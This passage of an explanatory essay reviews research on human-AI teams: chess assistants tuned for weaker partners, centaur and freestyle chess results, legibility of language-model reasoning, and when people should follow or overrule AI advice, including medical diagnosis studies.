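The weaker partners in these experiments were all programs. The closest later test with people is in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026), which studies an assistant that replaces one of a player's moves and then leaves the player to finish the game. In the example with moves A and B, this makes q zero, so the assistant should choose B.

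The researchers trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess to predict both people's moves and the results of their games at ratings from 400 to 2800. Let V(s) be the result it predicts if the person plays on from position s, and Q(s, m) the result if the assistant first plays m and the person then plays the rest. The assistant picks the move with the highest Q(s, m). The benefit of stepping in is

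Δ(s, m) = Q(s, m) − V(s)

and if the assistant can do so only once in a game, it should choose the moment at which the largest available Δ is highest. This rule is optimal if the model of the person is right.

Narayanan and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with the network playing both sides after the assistant's move. Across 500,000 positions, moves chosen for human follow-up did better than Stockfish's at every skill level, by just over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. A single move chosen with the player's skill in mind therefore makes little difference in a typical position.

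The simulations also covered games in which the assistant could step in repeatedly, which is closer to tag team. For players rated 800, the moves chosen for human follow-up beat Stockfish's even when the assistant made up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, they did so only when the assistant made up to about 5 per cent. The method assumes that the person will play all the remaining moves, which becomes less accurate the more often the assistant steps in. When the expert will usually continue, the engine's top move is the right one again, as move A was when q rose above 0.75.

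For the test with people, Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 players through chess clubs and had them play 600 games. The expected differences in ordinary positions were so small that a random sample might have required tens of thousands of games, so the researchers chose 100 positions in which their network predicted that the move chosen for human follow-up would have an advantage of at least 20 percentage points over both Stockfish's move and the move a typical player would make. Each person played ten games after a human move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after the move chosen for human follow-up.

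Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the moves chosen for human follow-up than after Stockfish's moves. The difference was more than 35 points at the lowest level. There was no difference at the highest level, although the network had predicted one of at least 20 points there too.

This is good evidence that the best move can be the wrong one to give an amateur, but only in positions the researchers picked because they expected that to be true. The experiment also doesn't separate helping the amateur from tricking the opponent. The opponent in every game was the same network that had predicted the results, set to the rating of the position, so a move could score well because it led this particular opponent into a mistake.

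The pattern across ratings suggests that tricking the opponent was not the whole explanation. The network was the opponent, so its predictions about the opponent's mistakes should have been about right at every level. If the predictions failed, the likely reason is that people played differently from the model of them. Strong players apparently followed up Stockfish's moves better than the network predicted, and weak players did worse. Some of the mismatch could also be chance, because there were so few players at each level and the positions were selected for their extreme predictions.

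Another limitation is that players could not reject the assistant's moves. They saw the board after each one and continued from there. In practice, a person can reject a recommendation that looks strange. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) analyses this case mathematically. It shows how to compute recommendations for someone who will follow only some of them, and these can differ from the decisions that would be best if the person followed them all. A partner for people has to allow for the chance that a person may refuse a good move, or accept it and then not know how to continue.

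People can also play hand and brain with an AI teammate, Maia, on a public website opened by Maia Chess (2024). *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied 21 club players who teamed up with Maia in a laboratory. Maia was set to a rating of 1500, while the players' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. Each played against a program close to their own level and could choose before every turn whether to be the hand or the brain.

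The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, but the players were unhappy with their partner. On average, they rated their satisfaction at 2.7 out of 6 and their trust at 3. In interviews, several described trying to guess what the AI was doing. One player in the role of hand wondered "why does it want me to move that piece?" Another said that being the brain took "double thinking", because they had to choose a piece and also work out what the AI would do with it. One became convinced that the AI was playing badly on purpose.

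Nargund and colleagues did not compare Maia with Leela or with a skill-compatible agent, so their study can't show which makes the best partner. It does show that training a program to play like people doesn't guarantee that people can follow its intentions. Maia's moves are typical of human players, but a teammate needs to know the plan behind a particular move, and naming a piece reveals very little of that plan. The novices in the earlier experiments were Maia programs, which don't try to work out what a partner intends, so they never had this difficulty.

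In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement similar to hand and brain, but outside chess. Participants played a game in which they tried to save as much forest as possible from a wildfire. An AI agent narrowed the available actions and the person chose from those left, which led to better decisions. A fire can't be tricked, so the improvement came entirely from helping the person. But the researchers had trained the agent to play alone. A partner that leaves the final choice to a person can therefore evidently be useful without modeling that person's mistakes, at least in a game where the remaining options are all reasonable.

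### Whether following up is a kind of understanding

Hamade and colleagues call an action interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up, so interpretability depends on who has to continue. That seems right, because a move that is clear to a master may confuse a beginner.

In a game with opponents, the team's result is a poor measure of how easily a weaker partner can follow an agent's moves, because a move that confuses the opposing novice raises the team's score without helping the partner. The partner's own losses are a better measure. By that measure, the best agent in hand and brain did not make its choices more interpretable to its partner, even though its team won.

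*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) applies a similar test, without an opponent, to language models. Many of these models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers cut off such chains at various points, gave the first part to a much weaker model and checked whether it could finish the problem. A chain's "transfer utility" is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points.

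They tested 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81 per cent of the problems but came eleventh on transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate at 70 per cent, came first. Across all the models, higher accuracy was associated with slightly lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39). As in chess, a strong model's work is not necessarily easy for a partner to continue, though it can be.

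The rankings hardly changed when Roytburg and colleagues used a different weak model, whereas the chess agents failed when their partner's style changed. One possible reason is that the chess agents had adapted to Maia, while the reasoning models had not adapted to any partner.

Roytburg and colleagues also point out that if a chain of reasoning begins by stating the answer, a weaker model can copy it and score perfectly on the test without following any reasoning. They therefore added a second measure, which is high when weaker models first reach the right answer at many different points along the chain and low when they all first reach it at the same point. The chess definition has a similar gap, since a player can easily continue from a simple winning position without understanding how it came about.

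A person who finds a model's written reasoning clear may still be mistaken about what produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined how much each step in such reasoning influences the result, and whether a reader could tell this from the text. It reports that the influential steps could be identified fairly easily when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right. Testing whether the weaker partner can follow up a move at least measures something they can do, rather than their impression of having understood.

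The definition is most useful when one party has to take over from another. Software developers face this when they let a strong, expensive model start a programming task and a cheaper one finish it. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that this can preserve much of the gain in quality while costing less than having the strong model do the whole task. When a weaker model handed off to a stronger one, the stronger model did better if it received less of the weaker one's record.

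The timing of the handover also matters. *AgentBaton* (2026) examined tasks that a weaker model failed after an early handover but completed after a slightly later one. By the later point, the strong model had usually produced a working draft and run or inspected it, leaving a narrower job such as fixing a particular fault. A strong partner can therefore make its work easier to continue by choosing when to stop, but it can't do this in tag team, where a coin decides the handover.

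Whether a weaker partner can continue from a step is a less useful test when a person has to supervise a machine. A supervisor needs to know whether the step is correct, and the partner can continue smoothly from a wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues examined how closely the ability to continue a chain of reasoning is related to the ability to verify it. In mathematics and logic, chains with higher transfer utility were also easier for weak models to verify. The link was weaker for questions that depend on facts, where a chain can be easy to continue but rest on a false claim that the weaker model cannot check.

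## What people added when they played chess with computers

Most of the weaker partners described so far were programs that imitate people. Real people have also teamed up with strong engines since the 1990s, often for prize money. Chess players call such a team a centaur, and the human makes the final choice of move. Centaurs won the best-known tournaments of the 2000s, and people still cite those wins as evidence that humans will stay useful as machines improve, although it is less clear what the humans contributed.

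### Kasparov's match with Topalov

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he tried playing with a computer instead of against one. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes this first match of "advanced chess", which he played against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a PC with a chess engine and a database of several million games.

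The engine checked the moves a player was considering for tactical mistakes, such as missing a short sequence that loses a piece. The database covered the known openings. That left the players to make long-term plans and find new ideas in the opening, and Kasparov thought creativity mattered even more than usual.

The result doesn't quite fit that view. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Topalov when both used computers, a month after beating him 4–0 at rapid chess without them. Kasparov said this was because the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. If so, the computer helped Topalov more, and any advantage Kasparov had in planning was too small to win him the match. But ten games are too few to be sure, and both players had little time to consult their computers.

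### Two amateurs with three computers

Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online tournaments in freestyle chess, which allows any kind of help. A team could include several people and several computers, and an engine could also play alone.

ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes the last eight teams in the first tournament. Six were titled players with computers. Only one was a chess engine playing alone, and a grandmaster (the highest title in chess) with a less powerful computer beat it easily. Two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra, with 16 and 32 processors, had already been eliminated.

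The remaining team, ZackS, was anonymous and played so well that spectators suspected Kasparov was behind it. It won the final 2.5–1.5 against a team led by the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified its members as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who had American ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. Some of the grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player that far behind should score about 0.3 per cent against them.

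The two amateurs explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They first picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience or what the engines agreed on. Each then analysed different candidates. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine tended to evaluate different types of position.

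They had also prepared thoroughly. In the third game of the final, they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games in the server's engine room, and chose their move order by guessing what Dobrov would find familiar. Their sixteenth move came from a recent correspondence game. At move 23, nearly every engine recommended a pawn move, but they moved their queen because they thought it would hinder Black's only sensible plan. They won, although that doesn't prove the queen move was better.

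Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their machines less well. "Weak" is a little misleading, because Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess but very good at using engines. The conclusion also rests on one tournament and a final decided by a single game. ZackS did well later but did not dominate. In a ranking by Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, the team was 33rd of 118. (Arno Nickel is a correspondence grandmaster who both played in the tournaments and reported on them.)

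Another team is better evidence for the claim. Anson Williams, a London engineer, and his teammates had no chess ratings. The Chess Drum's *Anson Williams… King of Freestyle Chess* quotes a record of 23 wins and one loss in 51 games over four major freestyle tournaments. Grandmasters, meanwhile, often failed to qualify for the finals.

### Did centaurs always beat engines?

People often say that centaurs were better than engines throughout this period. The list of winners seems to bear them out.

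| Final | Winner | Who was on the team |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | ZackS | Two amateurs |
| April 2006 | Zor_champ | A team in the United Arab Emirates using Hydra |
| July 2006 | Rajlich | The programmer of the engine Rybka, another international master and a grandmaster |
| October 2006 | Xakru | Two Czech players, one an international master |
| March 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen, a Danish club player |
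| June 2007 | Rajlich | Rybka's programmer and his wife, both international masters |
| September 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams's team |
| April 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio, an Italian correspondence player |

No engine won a title alone, but engines came closer than the list suggests. It is unclear how much the people on the winning team in the second tournament added to Hydra. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reports that Rybka, playing alone, finished third, one place behind its programmer, who used it as a partner. Games in that tournament were faster than in the first. The organisers then planned to slow them down again to give people a more constructive part, so they were choosing the rules partly to help the humans.

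In the fourth tournament, two teams let Rybka play the final automatically, and both tied for third. One of them, Nebula, had won the qualifier. Nickel (2006) notes in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* that Nebula lost its last game in the final and would have tied the winners on points if it had won. He calls the centaurs' dominance clear but lucky.

*Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that an engine also topped the sixth qualifier. The entry, Mission Control, was a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, and it scored 6.5 out of 8. About half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically, as did five of the ten who qualified. We would expect that proportion if human involvement made no difference, but the entrants' hardware varied too much for a fair test.

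In the final, Mission Control came only sixth, with 4 points out of 9. Its first-round loss shows that people could still exploit gaps in an engine's opening book, its stored list of replies. The opposing centaur, Flyingfatman, steered the game into a fashionable opening and played a fairly new move that was not in the book. The engine kept moving quickly when it needed to calculate for longer. A few moves later, the centaur began an attack that depended on a sacrifice too far ahead for the engine to find in time. Mission Control resigned soon after the engine found the sacrifice.

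A centaur can see further than its engine by stepping through a promising line and starting a new search from there. If the engine searches d plies deep and the person first goes k plies down the line, the analysis reaches

d + k plies

from the position on the board. The engine could search that deeply by itself, but it would have to spread its effort over many more lines. The person's contribution is to pick a line that deserves the extra depth.

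The difference between the qualifier and the final may be largely due to preparation. Players in the qualifier often knew little about their next opponent. By the final, they knew who the other nine finalists were and could look for weaknesses in an engine's opening book. In the previous tournament, both engine-only qualifiers had switched to centaur play for the final, and Nickel (2007), in *Freestyle Chess*, thought they feared such preparation. So part of what people added was tricking the opponent, as some skill-compatible agents also did.

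Dagh Nielsen, who won that tournament, used only one engine, running on two computers. One computer searched for the best move as deeply as it could, and the other compared the best two to four moves, so he could tell whether he had a real choice of moves. He thought the key was knowing which lines his engine searched too little and which positions it evaluated wrongly. A second engine might not have helped him much.

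People also lost points for their teams. In the third final, one player twice made the wrong move by slipping with the mouse, and the first slip turned an equal position into a lost one. Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, credits the winners' positional ideas but attributes many of that final's mistakes to human failure. In the sixth final, the international master Dennis Breder played as a centaur in only two of his nine games and still tied for second.

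Centaurs won the titles, but that doesn't show that adding a person to an engine usually helped. To measure synergy, organisers would have had to enter the same engine with and without a person, on the same hardware and with the same opening book.

### Comparing the quality of the moves

Results depend on luck and on the opposition, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, studied the moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to score 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. A performance is the set of at least 100 moves that one player or team made in an event.

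Regan measured how often a performance matched Stockfish's choice of move and how much its moves worsened the position on average, by Stockfish's evaluation. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top places. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching moves, but slightly fewer than half for average error.

These findings can both be true because

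average error = share of moves that differ × average cost of a differing move.

One team can agree with Stockfish more often than another and still have the same average error. Suppose the first team differs from Stockfish on 30 per cent of its moves and loses an average of 10 hundredths of a pawn on each of those, while the second differs on 40 per cent and loses an average of 7.5. Both have an average error of 3 hundredths of a pawn per move. People may have helped their teams find the best move more often but made larger mistakes when they went wrong, which would fit the mouse slips and time trouble. Teams that compared engines may also have tended to pick moves that most engines, including Stockfish, rate highly.

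The comparison on error was also somewhat unfair to the freestyle teams. The engines with the lowest errors played in matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while most freestyle games allowed an hour plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish's evaluations were also imperfect, because it spent at most about 20 seconds on most moves. Regan's analysis suggests that centaurs chose moves differently from engines, but does not suggest that their moves were clearly better.

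### The same players with and without engines

If a centaur's human supplies chess understanding, better chess players should make better centaurs. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* by following 112 players through three kinds of tournament up to 2017. The players had no help in conventional chess and could consult an engine in centaur chess. In engine chess, the engine chose every move, but people still selected the engine, adjusted its settings and prepared its opening book.

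The researchers estimated how a player's rating changes the odds of winning a game rather than drawing it:

log(P(win) / P(draw)) = b × rating + other factors

The other factors include the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces and the time allowed. A second equation does the same for the odds of losing rather than drawing. In conventional chess, the rating coefficient b for winning was 0.0048, so 100 extra rating points multiplied the odds of winning rather than drawing by e^0.48, or about 1.6. In centaur chess, b was 0.0001, so 100 extra points raised those odds by 1 per cent.

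Krakowski and colleagues then added a measure of how well a player had done in earlier centaur or engine tournaments. The table gives the values of b for both measures. An asterisk marks statistically significant values.

| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games analysed | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Chess rating: winning | 0.0048* | 0.0001 | −0.0208 |
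| Chess rating: losing | −0.0040* | −0.0009* | −0.0273 |
| Earlier results in the same format: winning | – | 0.0216* | 0.0366 |
| Earlier results in the same format: losing | – | −0.0084 | −0.4232* |

The two measures use different scales, so their coefficients can't be compared directly. A typical difference in earlier centaur results (one standard deviation) raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. The corresponding difference in engine chess lowered the chance of losing by 8.4 points. In conventional chess, a typical difference in rating raised the chance of winning by about 22 points.

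Playing skill mattered less because the engine did what strong players had been better at. The players' average rating was a little over 1800 and their engines' was 3155, so even a beginner with an engine could avoid most tactical mistakes. Clear mistakes were 84 per cent rarer in centaur games than in conventional ones. Having a stronger engine didn't detectably help, probably because everyone could get a good one. Some of the best were free, and others cost about $60.

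Players still differed in how they used their engines. Krakowski and colleagues suggest that some were better at choosing an engine for a particular opponent, adjusting its settings and preparing its openings. Consistent with this, players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. Stronger chess players were no better at working with engines, and may have been slightly worse in engine chess.

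However, the study didn't observe anyone selecting or tuning an engine. It found that people who had done well before tended to do well again, and better hardware could produce the same pattern. The evidence from engine chess is especially thin, at 122 games. Playing skill also still mattered, since higher-rated players lost slightly fewer centaur games. This effect was somewhat larger once the researchers accounted for engine strength, with an extra 100 rating points cutting the odds of losing rather than drawing by about 15 per cent.

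Programs can now do part of the remaining human work, choosing between engines. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen recalls that the human's main job was usually to decide which engine to trust when the engines disagreed. He quotes a report on a system by Zahavy and colleagues that combines up to ten versions of a chess program, each trained for a different strategy. When one approach fails, the system switches to another, and it played better than AlphaZero alone. Cowen's description leaves out much of what the freestyle players did, such as preparing for particular opponents and, in Nielsen's case, interpreting a single engine.

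### When almost every game is a draw

In 2017, an engine called Zor won the $20,000 Ultimate Challenge, a major freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. The fullest recent record of people playing with engines comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and the international federation allows them to use engines.

Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) covers the federation's 33rd world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Each of the 17 players met every other player once. Of the 136 games, 126 were draws, and the other 10 were wins by default after one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, died suddenly.

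Ten players therefore shared the title. The other six had also drawn with everyone, including Dronov, and finished half a point behind. Presumably they had finished their games against him before he died, in which case the championship depended on who still had a game with him in progress. The federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the next final, so it started with 15. Tani proposed postponing the one after that to 2027 because too few players might want to take part.

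One explanation for all these draws is that people no longer add anything to their engines. Another is that both sides now play so well that they almost never make a losing mistake. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so without such a mistake, even a person who improves on the engine's moves will draw.

A simple model shows how this could hide a real human contribution. Suppose an engine playing alone makes a losing mistake in a share e of its games, and a centaur does so in a smaller share c. If exactly one side makes such a mistake, the other side wins, and otherwise the game is drawn. The centaur's expected score against the engine is then

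½ + (e − c) / 2

If the engine errs in 20 per cent of games and the person catches half of those errors, the centaur scores 55 per cent. If the engine errs in only 0.2 per cent of games, the centaur scores 50.05 per cent even though the person still catches half the errors. It would take about 12,000 games to distinguish that score from chance, which is feasible for simulated centaurs but not for people who take days over each move.

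The correspondence results therefore show that play is close to perfect, but not whether people contribute to it. Every entrant was a person with access to engines, so there was no unaided engine for comparison. The engine's win in 2017 and the system that chooses between strategies make it likely that people now add little to the choice of moves. A better test would start from positions where one side is close to losing, so that a small improvement could save or win the game. Centaurs and unaided engines would play both sides of each position on identical hardware.

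## Deciding whose judgement to follow

A person and a chess engine playing as a team often prefer different moves, and someone has to choose between them. Doctors face the same choice when a diagnostic program disagrees with them about a scan. A second opinion helps only if the person deciding can tell often enough which of the two is right.

### How often the choice has to be right

Suppose a person answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a machine answers 90 per cent correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. Then

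- both are right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases
- only the machine is right in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent
- only the person is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent
- both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent.

At least one of them is right 98 per cent of the time, which makes teamwork look promising. But in 26 per cent of cases exactly one is right, and the team doesn't know which. If it settles a share s of these cases correctly, its accuracy is

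0.72 + 0.26 × s

To beat the machine's 90 per cent, s must be above 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 per cent. Always siding with the machine puts s exactly at that threshold, so the person improves the result only by spotting enough of the disagreements in which the machine is wrong. A team that tossed a coin whenever the two disagreed would score 85 per cent, five points less than the machine alone.

The threshold rises as the machine improves. If the machine were right 99 per cent of the time, the team would have to settle 96 per cent of these cases correctly, and even perfect choices would add only 0.8 percentage points.

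People and machines also tend to find the same questions hard. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for how often both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates. The correlation ρ is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to occur on the same questions. In the example, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.12ρ.

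| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only the machine right | Only the person right | Share the team must settle correctly | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18% | 8% | over 69% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 15% | 5% | over 75% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 12% | 2% | over 86% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 10% | 0% | impossible | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the largest possible gain over the machine shrinks from 8 points to 2. At 0.67, the person also gets wrong every question the machine gets wrong, so they can't correct any of its mistakes.

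Guo and colleagues make the stronger claim that when the correlation between two parties' errors exceeds some critical level, no rule for combining their answers and stated confidence can beat the better party. They assume that confidence follows bell curves of equal width. They also assume that when two parties with highly correlated errors disagree, both tend to be unsure, so their confidence gives little basis for choosing between them.

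Their simple formula for the critical value holds only when both parties are close to guessing. For the pair in the example, it gives 3.1, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. They also write that two parties who are each 80 per cent accurate can gain only if the correlation is below 0.8, but this doesn't follow from their formula. At a correlation of 0.8, exactly one of the two is still right in 6.4 per cent of cases, so a team that always followed the right party in those cases would be 3.2 percentage points more accurate than either party alone.

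In image-labelling data, Guo and colleagues found an average gain of 4.2 points for human-AI pairs below the critical value and almost none for pairs above it. They count 4,000 pairs, but their 145 people and 20 models can form only 2,900, so the figures need some caution. It is safe to conclude that shared errors shrink the gain, but the formula doesn't give a usable cut-off.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-5, a language model, and those of human forecasters. It was 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for the results of 43 social science experiments. The first figure may be higher partly because events that nobody could foresee make everyone wrong in the same direction.

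Byun and Wilder also analyse a person who doesn't know how accurate the AI is and wants a guarantee of doing better than alone. This is a guarantee of augmentation, which is easier to achieve than synergy. They assume that the person knows how the AI's forecasts relate to their own, but not how closely they track the truth. In the simplest version of the model, the guarantee is possible if

largest possible shared error < smallest possible link between AI and truth × share of noise in the person's forecasts

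The shared error and the link are both covariances. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent or negatively correlated, the person can always gain by making a small adjustment towards the AI, provided the AI tracks the truth at least slightly. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be more informative, or the person less accurate, for the adjustment to help.

The researchers tried several prompts to make GPT-5's errors differ from people's. Only one, a request for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, made the correlation between the two sets of errors negative. With this prompt, GPT-5's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but its forecasts became slightly more useful to a partner, because the error of the combined forecast fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049.

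### A manager for two chess programs

Choosing between two chess moves is harder than choosing between two answers, because the value of a move depends on who plays the moves after it. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) studied this with a simulated human-engine team. Maia, set to a rating of 1900, stood in for the human, and its partner was Leela without search. The team played any move that both preferred, and a third program, the manager, chose between their two moves when they disagreed.

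In the first experiment, Maia and a weak version of Leela were about equally strong. Each team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, playing each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with an expert manager, shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Team with an expert manager, best result | 0.50 |
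| Team with a manager trained on outcomes | 0.54 |
| Team with an approximate oracle | 0.80 |

The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish, which picked whichever of the two moves it rated higher. At its greatest search depth, it would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself. As a manager, it scored at most 0.50, barely more than with the shallowest search.

Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", an expert's tendency to overestimate what others can do. Like any ordinary engine, Stockfish assumes strong play after the move it picks, but here Maia and Leela have to play the moves that follow.

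The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess. It received only the position, not the two recommended moves, and chose whether to follow Maia or Leela. To train it, the researchers took positions where the two disagreed and played the game to the end after each move, with the current manager making the later choices. They then trained the next version to pick the player whose move had led to the better result, and repeated the process. The manager therefore learned from how games turned out when this particular team played on. It had also practised against this opponent, which may explain part of its lead over the expert.

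The oracle shows what a much better manager might achieve. Whenever the teammates disagreed, it simulated the rest of the game after each proposed move, with the stronger teammate playing on, and picked the move with the better outcome. It could do this only because it had a copy of the opponent from which to work out the opponent's replies. Shoresh and Loewenstein take its score of 0.80 as evidence of vast room for synergy. But some of that room is out of reach in a real game, because nobody can foresee exactly which mistakes an opponent will make.

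The researchers also examined how the trained manager made its choices. Its network gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones, so it had learned some chess. It gave no extra weight to the squares in Maia's or Leela's preferred moves, which suggests that it judged how strong each player was in a position instead of comparing their moves.

People would benefit from learning the manager's rule, but no single feature of the position, such as the number of pieces or available moves, explained its choices well. A large network that used only such features still scored 0.47. A simple weighted sum of them always picked the same player, so the manager's rule was too complicated to teach as a list of tips.

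Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired the same Maia with three progressively stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. With the weakest of the three, both practical managers still beat Leela alone, and the expert did better than the trained manager. Neither manager produced any synergy with the other two versions. The oracle still produced synergy with them, and it rarely chose Maia's move. Apparently, the weaker player helped through a few decisions with large effects, which are hard to find among the many disagreements where the stronger player is right.

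The study involved no people. A human in a freestyle tournament could also do more than these managers, such as asking the engine to analyse both moves further before choosing.

### When people overrule the machine

A person usually acts as both adviser and manager. In the example with 80 and 90 per cent accuracy, the team can beat the machine only if the person sometimes overrules it. Overruling a wrong answer gains a point, and overruling a right one loses a point.

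Campagner and colleagues turn this into formal conditions for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that when the person and the machine agree, the team keeps their shared answer. Synergy then occurs if and only if

- the person is right more than half the time when the team follows the person against the machine, and
- the machine is right more than half the time when the team follows the machine against the person.

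If the machine is more accurate overall, the first condition is enough. These results don't require independent errors or any theory of how people decide. However, the conditions come close to restating the definition of synergy. They help diagnose why a team failed, but don't help predict whether a new one will succeed.

The researchers applied them to seven sets of medical diagnoses. Doctors first gave their own judgement, then saw the suggestion of a real or simulated AI system and made a final decision. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show how often the final decision was correct when only the doctor or only the AI had been right, and how often it needed to be correct for synergy if doctors always kept an answer they shared with the AI.

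| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Settled correctly | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 55% | 68% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% | 68% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 56% | 57% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 69% | 58% |
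| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 52% |

Synergy appeared in the last three studies, but in none of the studies where the AI was more accurate than the doctors. In the first four, the doctors settled disagreements only slightly better than chance.

The assumption about shared answers did not always hold. In the X-ray study, doctors changed the answer in about 14 per cent of the cases where they and the AI had agreed, and more of these changes were wrong than right. The team still did well because it settled disagreements accurately.

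Campagner and colleagues explain the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it, but their counts suggest that the doctors overruled the AI too often. When the doctors in those four studies disagreed with the AI, they kept their first answer 74 per cent of the time. They kept 86 per cent of their correct answers, but also 66 per cent of their wrong ones.

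### Whether confidence helps people choose

In principle, a person should follow the machine whenever

P(machine right | its confidence) > P(person right | their own confidence)

The machine's confidence is useful here only if it is higher when the machine is right than when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much this matters. In each of 100 trials, 110 participants watched coloured dots for three seconds, said which of four colours was most common, and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and learned the correct one.

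The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five simulated assistants. They measured how informative an assistant's confidence ratings were by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the ratings don't help tell correct answers from wrong ones. The last column below shows the chance that the person, the assistant or both were right, assuming independent errors and average accuracy.

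| AI accuracy | How informative its confidence was | Person before advice | Person after advice | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 85% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 85% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 84% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 84% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 81% |

People did about as well as the AI alone when the ratings were useless, and beat it by 12 points when the ratings were nearly perfect. The assistant that was right only 55 per cent of the time helped people more than the three that were right 66 per cent of the time but had less informative ratings. An organisation that chose an assistant by accuracy alone could therefore pick a worse partner.

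A person who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so in that case only accuracy matters. The experiment also made the ratings unusually easy to use, because people found out after every trial whether the AI had been right, which they may never learn outside a laboratory.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied less orderly conditions. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. Over 24 games, teams answered three-part bonus questions. The players first agreed on an answer, then saw their two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

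The players' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for a randomly chosen AI teammate and 81.7 per cent for the teams' final answers. Someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6 per cent, so the teams did better than either AI could have done alone.

At least one of the three initial answers was right in 81.2 per cent of cases, slightly less than the teams' final score. The teams could exceed this apparent limit because players could discuss the explanations and give a new answer. The theorem by Guo and colleagues does not cover such discussion.

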